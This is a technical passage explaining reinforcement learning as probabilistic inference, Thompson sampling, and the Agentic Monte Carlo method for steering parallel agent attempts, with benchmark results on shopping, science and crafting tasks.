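An agent may also be uncertain about how its environment works, and its actions can reduce that uncertainty. Suppose an old tool solves 60% of tasks, while a new one solves either all tasks or none, with equal probability. Over ten tasks, always using the old tool solves six on average. Trying the new tool once, and keeping it only if it works, solves 7.7 on average. An agent that treats each use of the new tool as a separate coin flip expects it to work only 50% of the time, so it never tries it. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that the popular way of treating reinforcement learning as inference can perform poorly even on very basic exploration problems. A small modification gives algorithms that provably perform well. The paper connects these algorithms with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one plausible hypothesis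 about its environment and acts as if it were true.

### Agentic Monte Carlo

Hwang and colleagues designed Agentic Monte Carlo to sample from this kind of posterior over trajectories, with a fixed agent as the prior. They explain in a footnote that they treat the environment's behaviour as part of the policy and track only the resulting states, so their posterior includes the environment's randomness, as in the coin example.

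This is less of a problem for the method than for a trained policy, because the method runs many attempts in parallel. It can keep an attempt in which the coin has already landed heads and drop one in which it landed tails, so the surviving attempt really earns its reward. But the method has to be able to copy and discard attempts, which is easy in a simulated shop and impossible once an agent has sent an email or spent someone's money.

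To decide which attempts to copy, the exact method needs the value of each state s:

V(s) = log E[exp(future reward/β) | s]

This value gives too much weight to good outcomes of chance events still to come, for the same reason that the posterior favours the bet. Hwang and colleagues instead train a smaller model to predict ordinary future reward, which is simpler but introduces some bias. In the coin example, this bias would help, because an attempt that had committed to the bet but not yet flipped the coin would get a weight of 2.7 instead of 27.4.

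The researchers tested the method with 15 attempts per task and scored the attempt with the highest reward. These are some of their results for agents using ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning with actions:

| Task and agent | One attempt | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| Shopping, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
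| Science, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Crafting, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| Crafting, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

On the shopping and science tasks, choosing the best of 15 unsteered attempts gave 86% to 94% of the method's improvement over a single attempt. Steering the attempts towards the posterior added the rest. Steering mattered much more for the weaker agent on the crafting task, where it nearly doubled the score. On science tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, the method needed 25 attempts to overtake GRPO training of the same model.

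With GPT-5.1 on the crafting task, steering worsened the result. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the agent's attempts were too short and too similar for the value model to learn which were promising, and that the method therefore dropped some good ones. The prior's variety is useful here because it gives the search more to choose from, even though the user receives only one trajectory.
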